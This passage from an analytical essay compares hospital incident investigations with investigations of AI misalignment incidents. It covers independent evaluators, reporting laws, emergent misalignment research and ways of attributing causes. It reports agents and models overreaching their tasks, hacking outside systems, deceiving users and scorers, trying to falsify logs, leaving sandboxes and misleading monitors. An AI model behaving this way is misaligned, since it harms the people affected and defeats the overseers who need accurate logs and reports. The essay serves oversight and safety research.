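Most of what the public knows about these AI failures comes from the companies that made the models. xAI reported on its own prompt, OpenAI on its own agents and Anthropic on its own tests, and each chose what to publish. One view is that the investigator matters more than the choice between methods such as RCA and SEIPS. On this view, the investigator should be independent, know how to investigate, and be able to check later whether anything changed.

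The hospital evidence supports parts of this view. Human factors specialists investigating aviation incidents typically found far more contributory factors than the Australian hospital teams found in theirs, and those teams had little human factors training. At the Swedish hospital, many recommendations lapsed when the responsible manager left. There is less evidence on independence. In September, Anthropic contradicted its July diagnosis before any outside investigator had published findings on those incidents, so a company can sometimes correct itself. But by then it had agreed to let METR examine the same incidents, which gave it a good reason to be candid.

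### England's national investigator

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) employs professional investigators to look into risks that affect patients across England. It took its present form in October 2023, under the Health and Care Act 2022. The Act lets HSSIB's investigators enter premises, inspect and remove documents or equipment, and require people to answer questions. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly gives false information, commits an offence.

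The Act also requires HSSIB to keep witness statements confidential, with exceptions such as a serious and continuing danger to patients. Other bodies that want the material usually have to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the risk of deterring future witnesses.

HSSIB has no role in deciding blame, legal liability or discipline, and lawyers generally can't use its reports as evidence in court. A nurse who tells HSSIB that she skipped a check therefore has less to fear than one who tells her manager. The drawback is that the patient's family may never see what she said.

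HSSIB can't compel anyone to carry out its recommendations. An organisation that receives one must reply in writing with the actions it proposes to take, but HSSIB can't overrule a disappointing reply like the one the Royal College of Ophthalmologists sent after the wrong-lens investigation. HSSIB's predecessor had none of these legal powers when it carried out that investigation and relied on cooperation. It still learned about the missing mouse, the unhelpful software and the checks staff skipped, so an investigator can find out a lot without compulsion if the hospital is willing.

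A national body can also investigate only a small fraction of incidents, and its independence depends partly on the government. In 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects English hospitals and can prosecute them. Staff might speak less freely to investigators who worked for their regulator, even if they had the same legal protection as before.

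A national investigator is most useful when an incident involves several organisations. HSSIB found that a single hospital struggles to coordinate such investigations, so they often cover only one part of a patient's care. Investigations of AI incidents face the same difficulty. Anthropic's case involved Irregular, which built the exercises, and the organisations whose systems Claude entered, and no outside body had the authority to question all of them.

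### What METR asked for

METR published the proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of misalignment incidents, or at least to review them in depth.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first concerns what the model did:

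- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards?
- How did the model's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or collude with other copies?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The second group of questions concerns causes: whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would reliably remove its causes. Hospital investigators could borrow the last question, since the lens hospital's action plan would not have reliably removed the causes of its incident.

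To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like them to be able to retrain the model without parts of its training data to see whether its behaviour changes. This applies the removal test to training and is probably the most expensive request. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

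The table compares these requests with the terms of two investigations.

| What METR's proposal asks for | OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic's September agreement, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | No access to the research model behind most of the attack | Not specified |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the incidents |
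| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions | Staff may share confidential information |
| Searching the training data | Training was out of scope | Not specified |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for two days at the end of July. After they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. They think the extra data greatly strengthened their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits on OpenAI's models, mostly because there was far too much text for three people to read.

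OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In a summary of their work, Wijk and colleagues note that their review also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Fortune (2026) reports that their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own postmortem to 37. The public could therefore learn a great deal from their analysis about what the agents did, but had to rely mainly on OpenAI's postmortem to learn why the company had not stopped them.

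OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

These terms were better than those of two months earlier, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) published account of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who needs the communications department's approval cannot credibly claim independence, even if the department changes nothing.

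In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues admit that the possibility of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and their candour is admirable, but this influence is more worrying than the redactions because readers can't tell which sentences they softened.

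Anthropic's September agreement addressed some of these problems. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR needed, and it published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Anyone can now check the company's reading of the transcript, including people the company would never invite to investigate. A transcript can't replace access to the model's training, because it shows how the model reasoned but not which rewards led it to reason that way.

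### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work continuously inside their companies. They might notice a problem before it becomes an incident, or at least know whom to ask afterwards.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto METR's published conclusions.

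Redaction can still keep important evidence from readers. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

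Such redactions could distort an incident report's account of what caused the failure. A company loses little by publishing a misleading prompt or a network fault that it has since fixed, while details of its training methods are valuable to rivals. The public record may therefore contain plenty of evidence about the deployment context and little about training, even when training contributed more to the failure.

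OpenAI's programme started later and gives narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them, and the team may publicly explain the limits on its work.

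Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for a six-week assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the assessment and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

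Under its terms, Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. That restriction would have been a serious obstacle in the Hugging Face case, because the research model behind most of the attack was used only internally. An investigator under the same rule could have published findings only about GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity.

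Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

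The lack of Slack access may matter more than it sounds. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know what some staff had known about the message board since May. An evaluator who could read the staff's messages might have made the connection, but one who could interview only approved people about an agreed subject probably would not have known to look for it.

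OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

### Can an invited investigator be independent?

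Some critics think even Anthropic's arrangement is not independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR were held to accountants' rules on conflicts of interest, it would probably have to withdraw.

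The criticism about staffing may become less true, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Social ties are harder to avoid when few people have the necessary skills. The strongest criticism is about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access. The bad publicity this would attract gives METR some protection, but much less than a law would. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

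Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want the United States to create a public investigator. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, the only outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

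The proposed agency could compel documents and testimony and hire outside experts such as METR. To protect the companies, it would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, limit the investigation to that incident, and keep some information confidential. It would also take priority over other agencies so that a company would not face several investigations of the same event.

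Such an agency would remove the dilemma in Wijk and colleagues' footnote, because if OpenAI could not refuse the next investigation, investigators would not have to worry about discouraging it. The agency could also protect witnesses if Congress copied HSSIB's rules. OpenAI's employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell investigators, because several states are suing the company and cite the Hugging Face attack. An engineer who admits to an outside researcher that she ignored a warning may presumably have to repeat that admission in court.

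There is still a good case for voluntary access. It is available now, whereas a new agency would need an act of Congress, a budget and staff with scarce skills. It is also fast. OpenAI brought in outsiders within days of its admission, while NTSB investigations often last more than a year. In that time, an AI company may have replaced the model several times. Companies may also volunteer material that investigators would not think to subpoena. OpenAI repeatedly gave its investigators more data when they found gaps, and the investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent.

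These advantages depend on a company's goodwill, which is least likely when the company has most to hide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Companies might also give little weight to a public body's findings, since the NTSB and HSSIB can only recommend changes. A public body could work alongside the voluntary arrangements. Evaluators already inside a company could establish the first facts within days, and a public investigator could take over the few cases serious enough to justify compelling the company to cooperate.

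### What the law requires companies to report

No general law yet requires a full public postmortem after an AI incident. Three sets of rules require reports to officials, and they differ in how much information about causes the reports must include.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most demanding. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Under the code, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

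The Code asks the company for a root cause analysis that covers the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed or circumvented safeguards. These examples correspond to user interaction, deployment context and oversight. The factors could include training, but this passage does not mention it, so a company could probably submit a plausible analysis that hardly discussed how it had trained the model.

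Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days, then investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article does not use the term "root cause", but before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

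This is a sensible rule for AI. In the infusion pump case, somebody threw away the tubing, and nobody could establish who had made the mistake. AI companies can lose evidence just as easily, for example by overwriting a model or deleting its logs. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt their shared service in July, they wiped the agents' message board. They had good reason to act quickly, but an investigator would have wanted a copy first. Article 73 would not have applied, since the agents were running in an internal test and were not a high-risk product on the European market.

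California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the least information about causes. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to explain why the incident happened.

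The law's definition is also narrow. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents injured nobody and were mainly trying to deceive an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Hospitals learned long ago to study near misses, but a law that requires reports only after injuries will leave out most of them.

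### What forty-four incidents show together

Even when each incident is investigated well, someone still needs to compare the results. Hospitals learned this from the potassium chloride deaths, and the VA learned it from the suicides on its wards.

The closest AI equivalent is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception.

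The collection supports conclusions that no single case could. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and was deceptive, so hiding unauthorised work looks like more than an occasional quirk. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had used it. That finding suggests a remedy for the whole industry, whereas a company looking at one fabricated result might have corrected only that model.

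The figures don't show how common such behaviour is. METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, probably because Anthropic publishes more such reports. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the severity of the incidents, seven of which involved Opus 4.7 itself. Human graders should check a sample of its grades, particularly for those seven.

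The reassuring conclusion about monitoring may also be going out of date. In the later Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, and in October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A pooled collection needs regular updates, especially when models change every few months.

In the 2026 incidents, two of the Claude models lost access to their targets before they attacked outsiders, and many of the Hugging Face agents had impossible tasks. Each case on its own looks like a broken exercise to repair, but together they suggest that every company should check for impossible tasks before a test begins and give its agents an acceptable way to stop. To measure the danger, an investigator would also need to count the impossible tasks that ended harmlessly, which incident reports leave out.

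Companies are unlikely to give competitors such detailed records, but the two anonymous cases in METR's collection show that they will share some with an intermediary they trust. California must publish an anonymised summary of its incident reports each year from 2027. The reports need not explain causes, so officials will be able to count incidents but may learn little about why they happened. The EU's AI Office is better placed to find patterns, because the Code asks companies to send it their root cause analyses and any related data on near misses.

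## Which hospital lessons carry over to AI models

AI companies could copy several hospital practices, including pooling incident reports, but some people doubt that they should copy hospitals at all. In a discussion of high-reliability organisations (those that do dangerous work with very few accidents) on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that most lessons from aviation and medicine will not transfer to AI. The reason given was that nobody understands AI well enough to write a useful checklist for it, as people can for medicine. On this view, a company that copies the checklist anyway may end up with symbolic precautions, which its staff may get used to skipping when nothing goes wrong. The participant also doubted that hospitals are very reliable, since they still make many errors despite nearly eliminating a few specific ones. But the participant thought it important to copy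 the habit of reporting problems without fear of punishment.

A more detailed version of the objection appears in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Engineers who build a sensor for a spacecraft know exactly what it should do and in what conditions, and they understand it well enough to predict the results of their tests. Nobody could specify so exactly what an AI that founds and runs a company should do, because the company will face choices nobody has thought of yet. The author still thinks very powerful AI will need equal rigour, since it would have to work the first time, but does not know how to achieve this.

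These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can certify a model as safe in advance, but investigating a failure requires less understanding. Hospitals have no detailed theory of why a nurse's attention lapses, yet they could prevent potassium chloride deaths by taking the vials off the wards. One reply to the essay makes a similar point about Nancy Leveson's methods, which let engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid, and the conditions that make them possible, without specifying everything the system should do. The objection is much stronger for failures unlike any earlier ones, and an investigation is useless after a disaster that leaves nobody able to act on the findings.

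Hospitals have had trouble borrowing safety methods from other industries. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) classified 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams that had looked for hazards before anyone was hurt. On a ranking taken from industry, 35 of the measures were weak and only one was strong. The researchers partly blame the ranking, which counts both a lecture and a realistic team simulation as "training" and ignores whether a remedy fits the hazard. AI companies should therefore check each practice they borrow against the ways models differ from staff.

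### Reruns, copies and witnesses

Investigators can rerun a model from the moment of failure, which they can't do with a nurse. Reruns and simulations also make remedies much quicker to test. A trial of ways to prevent wrong-lens operations might need 94,000 operations in each group, whereas Anthropic needed 150 runs of its simulated hacking exercise to see a large difference between models. Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

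However, Mythos 5.1 did so only when it had correctly concluded that the exercise was a simulation. A nurse practising on a mannequin also knows that nobody can die, so her mistakes are an imperfect guide to what she would do on the ward. AI companies still need to count what happens in real use, as hospitals do, even though this is slower.

Another difference is that one nurse's bad habit affects only her own patients, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy. The copies' outputs vary from run to run, but their tendencies are the same. This makes a flaw more dangerous, but it also makes a repair more valuable because one new version can replace every copy.

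It also makes second opinions less useful. Hospitals prefer to have two nurses calculate a dose independently, but two copies of one model are unlikely to be as independent. Even a different model may accept the first model's claims too easily. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation was built on another Claude model, Opus 4.8.

A model's account of its own reasons needs at least as much checking as a witness's. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic's researchers asked the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it dismissed this figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. A nurse might also revise her story under questioning, but with a model, investigators can put the same question to many copies and see how much the answers vary.

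Investigators can also check a model's account against the log of its actions. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tested ways of falsifying their logs, so companies should keep logs where the model cannot alter them.

### Retraining staff and retraining models

Retraining staff is a weak remedy because it depends on each person remembering the lesson on a busy day, and the hospital has to repeat it for every new employee. It also often addresses the wrong problem, since a nurse who forgets to ask about allergies usually knows that she should. Wong and Pawlicki therefore advise investigators to find out why earlier training failed before prescribing more of it.

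This advice applies to models too. Mythos 5 could usually recognise output from real systems when it saw each item on its own, so more training in that skill would probably have achieved little. It needed training to stop when it was unsure.

Every copy of a retrained model keeps the change, whereas hospital staff need refresher training. But retraining may also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, or fail to correct all the behaviour it was meant to.

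### How narrow training spreads

Much of the evidence on how bad behaviour spreads comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

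Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens the malicious characters, because they are likely to give such advice. Their experiments support this explanation. Amplifying a "toxic persona" feature in the internal activity of ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and suppressing the feature in models trained on bad advice reduced their misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a similar set of features throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

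Even so, nobody can yet fully predict where a change will spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, though a model's internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of where it would appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still calls its breadth an open question.

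Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, but ordinary training can spread a habit too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. But later training spread the habit to those responses too.

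OpenAI withdrew the nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, also had the goblin habit, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* adds that OpenAI put a line about the habit in the system prompt for Codex.

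### Repairs that look complete

Retraining can also repair a model quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its malicious answers. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal even after longer retraining, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the original fault from spreading to other answers without fully correcting it.

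In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used far more data and still found traces of the fault. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no malicious answers to the standard test questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, as in the insecure-code training, malicious answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. Even at that low rate, a popular product would give many malicious answers.

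Mixing good data with bad left a fault much larger than the ordinary questions showed. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to those questions were malicious, compared with 22.3% when the coding prompt was used. A developer who used only the ordinary questions would have thought the model was safe.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable in that setting, so that the model does not learn to behave badly everywhere. Anthropic has used it to train its own models. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that teaches a model to adopt Hitler's persona. Their instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This mostly worked when the model was later used without a system prompt. But a system prompt telling it never to adopt unexpected characters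 often brought the persona back, presumably because the wording was so similar to the training instruction.

These experiments are small and artificial, and the researchers still consider the methods useful. But the results do suggest that a company should test a retrained model both in conditions that resemble the original failure and in unrelated conditions where a side effect might appear. Passing the usual tests is roughly equivalent to meeting a hospital's process measure, because it shows that the training took place and had some effect, but not that the fault is gone.

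Good behaviour can spread as well. Anthropic found that its newest models were less prone to biased reasoning, although it had not tracked the problem closely while training them. But the improvement was uneven. In simulated coding tasks that a model could not finish without leaving its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. Mythos 5.1 still caused severe harm in a third of runs of the hacking exercise.

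Developers may also hesitate to retrain because of the side effects. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that some effective defences made models less coherent or worse at learning harmless tasks. Anthropic left some alignment tasks out of Mythos 5's training partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness, so it gave up a useful remedy partly to avoid a side effect that the remedy may not have had.

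### A proposed ranking of AI remedies

In hospitals, the strongest remedies control a hazard "without significant human interaction" (*Fall prevention through a systems approach*). The equivalent for AI would be to prefer remedies that depend as little as possible on the model's good behaviour. The ranking below, from strongest to weakest, is a proposal based on this principle, not an established standard.

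| Rank | Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing access | Taking working login details out of a hacking exercise | The model may need the access for legitimate work |
| 2 | Isolating the environment | Running the exercise on a network with no route to the internet | Staff may misconfigure it, or the model may find a gap |
| 3 | Monitoring with authority to stop | Software that halts a run when the model reaches the internet | The monitor may miss the problem or believe the model's excuse |
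| 4 | Retraining | Rewarding the model for stopping at impossible tasks | The effect may be partial or spread to other behaviour |
| 5 | Changing prompts | Adding a sentence about which systems are in scope | The model may disregard it, and every operator has to include it |

Removing a model's access is more reliable than isolating its environment. A model can't use a password it doesn't have, however badly it behaves, but it may look for a way out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to be isolated already, and OpenAI's agents found two holes in the same service. Isolation therefore needs regular testing, preferably by people or models that are trying to escape.

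Ranking monitoring above retraining is more debatable, because some monitors perform poorly. The automatic blocks Anthropic tried on the incident transcripts would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow. A retrained model that rarely attacked anyone would be safer than a badly behaved model with that monitor.

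Monitoring should still rank above retraining when it works, because it can stop a model whose retraining has failed. It also helps with faults nobody thought to train against. But the monitor should not rely only on the model's stated reasons, and it needs to be authorised to stop the run. A monitor that only sends an alert should rank below retraining, because staff may misjudge the alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

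The case for ranking prompts last is also not clear-cut. A prompt is quick to change and easy to reverse, and in Anthropic's reruns a direct note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 completely. But a scope reminder lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. A prompt also protects only the deployments that include it, while retraining protects even the customers of a business that writes careless prompts.

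This low ranking applies to prompts that ask a model to behave better. It doesn't apply to correcting a harmful prompt, which removes a hazard. If the garden shop deleted its instruction not to refer customers to the telephone line, it would remove one of the causes of the dog's illness. Adding "be careful with poisons" would be a reminder, which is a much weaker remedy.

Liberati and colleagues' point about fit also applies here. No network barrier would have made GPT-4o less sycophantic, because the harm came through the conversation itself. A company can respond to such a fault by withdrawing the model, which is an extreme form of removing access, or by relying on monitoring and retraining. It may also need several remedies at once, since a new prompt can take effect the same day but retraining may take weeks.

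AI companies could test this ranking more easily than hospitals can test theirs. They could run the same simulated incident with one remedy at a time, then with combinations, and count how often the model causes harm. They should include models with different faults, because a remedy that works on a confused model may fail on one that keeps trying to continue.

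## How to divide attribution between training, context, users and oversight

Tests that change one remedy at a time produce numbers, which investigators may want to convert into shares of the failure. An investigator who has found causes at all four levels, as in the garden shop, could name one primary cause, give each cause a percentage, or report a separate finding and remedy at each level without percentages. Separate findings are usually the best choice, although the arguments for the other two options are stronger than they first appear.

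### Naming one primary cause

Identifying a primary cause helps a company decide what to fix first. The systems-based investigations at the English mental health trust produced about nineteen actions each, and a manager who could fund only two would want to know which two to choose. Sometimes one cause does dominate. If a model's answers recover as soon as engineers fix a compiler bug, a report that gave equal space to every lesser factor would make the necessary repair harder to identify.

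Officials also want an early answer about the cause. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), companies answer the question "What is the likely cause?" in the European Commission's reporting template and give definitive root causes in the final report.

But several causes usually pass the removal test, and the test can't rank them. Investigators then choose on other grounds, such as which cause is the most unusual or which belongs to another company. In September, Anthropic called the misconfigured network the "proximate cause" of its hacking incidents, which suggests that it was nearest to the harm. But the models chose to attack later, so their choices were nearer. Anthropic added that the network error had exposed a second failure, in the models. This addition matters more than the label because, if the company had stopped at its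 July diagnosis, it might have sealed the network and left the model unchanged.

### Giving each cause a percentage

The best argument for percentages is that the Shapley value offers a principled way to calculate them. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the value comes from economics, where its original purpose was to divide a profit fairly among producers who had earned it together. Each producer's share is the average amount the profit rises when that producer joins the others, with producers joining one at a time. The average covers every possible order of joining, because the rise may depend on who is already there.

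Mu and Najib (2026) apply the method to harm in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their version, the shares add up to the harm that the parties could have avoided. Parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and a party's share does not fall when its influence grows.

In their example, two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The cars crash only if both fail to stop, so the chance of a crash would have been 12% if both had braked, 20% if only the first had, and 60% if only the second had. The first car's failure to brake adds 48 percentage points to the risk if the second car brakes (from 12% to 60%) and 80 points if it doesn't (from 20% to 100%), which averages 64. By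 the same method, the second car's share is 24 points. Although neither car braked, the first gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

AI investigators can measure the numbers this method needs. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the rate of severe harm was about 80% for Mythos 5 and 30% for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Nobody has measured the rate in a sealed environment, but this example assumes it would be 0%, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the real incidents.

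There are then two faults to add, the worse model and the open network, starting from a newer model in a sealed environment:

- If the network opens first, the rate of harm rises from 0% to 30%. Replacing the newer model with Mythos 5 then raises it to 80%. The network has added 30 points and the model 50.
- If Mythos 5 comes first, the rate stays at 0% because the environment is still sealed. Opening the network then raises it to 80%. The model has added nothing and the network 80 points.

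Averaging over the two orders gives the model 25 points and the environment 55.

### Why the shares mislead

Sealing the network would remove all of the harm, and replacing the model would remove 50 of the 80 points, or more than 60%. But a reader told that the environment accounted for 55 of the 80 points, or about 70%, would probably expect a sealed network to remove 70% of the harm and a better model to remove 30%.

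These two effects add up to 130 points, although there are only 80 to remove. The sum counts 50 points twice because they occur only when both faults are present. The Shapley method gives half of those 50 points to each fault. This is a sensible convention for dividing a profit, but the experiment doesn't show that the model is responsible for half of those points.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how much of a disease each exposure causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the separate shares can add up to more than 100%. The shares can be wrong even when nobody has more than one exposure. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, one exposure affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and another affects a different 30% and triples theirs. Calculated separately, the exposures account for 16.7% and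 37.5% of cases, or about 54% together. Calculated jointly, they account for only about 44%, because each separate calculation leaves out of its total the cases that the other exposure adds.

Readers may also assume that whatever share is left over is unexplained. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes people citing estimates that the major risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer to imply that the other 75% has no known cause.

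Another problem is that the shares depend on what the model is compared with. The table repeats the calculation for Mythos 5 with different comparison models, using rounded rates from Anthropic's exercise.

| Comparison model | Its rate of severe harm | Points for Mythos 5 | Points for the open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 20 | 60 |
| Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | 30% | 25 | 55 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10% | 35 | 45 |
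| A model that never misbehaves | 0% | 40 | 40 |

Mythos 5 behaves the same way in every row. A company that wanted to blame the network could choose Opus 4.8 for the comparison, a critic could choose the ideal model, and both would do the arithmetic correctly. The right choice depends on the question. A model that did not yet exist is a poor standard for judging what a company should have done before an incident, but a good one for deciding what to do next.

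The shares also depend on whether the investigator lists related faults together or separately. Anthropic's exercise had no solution within its permitted scope, which is arguably a separate fault from the open network. If the investigator lists the two separately and assumes that severe harm requires both, the model's share falls from 25 points to about 17, and the two environmental faults get about 32 each.

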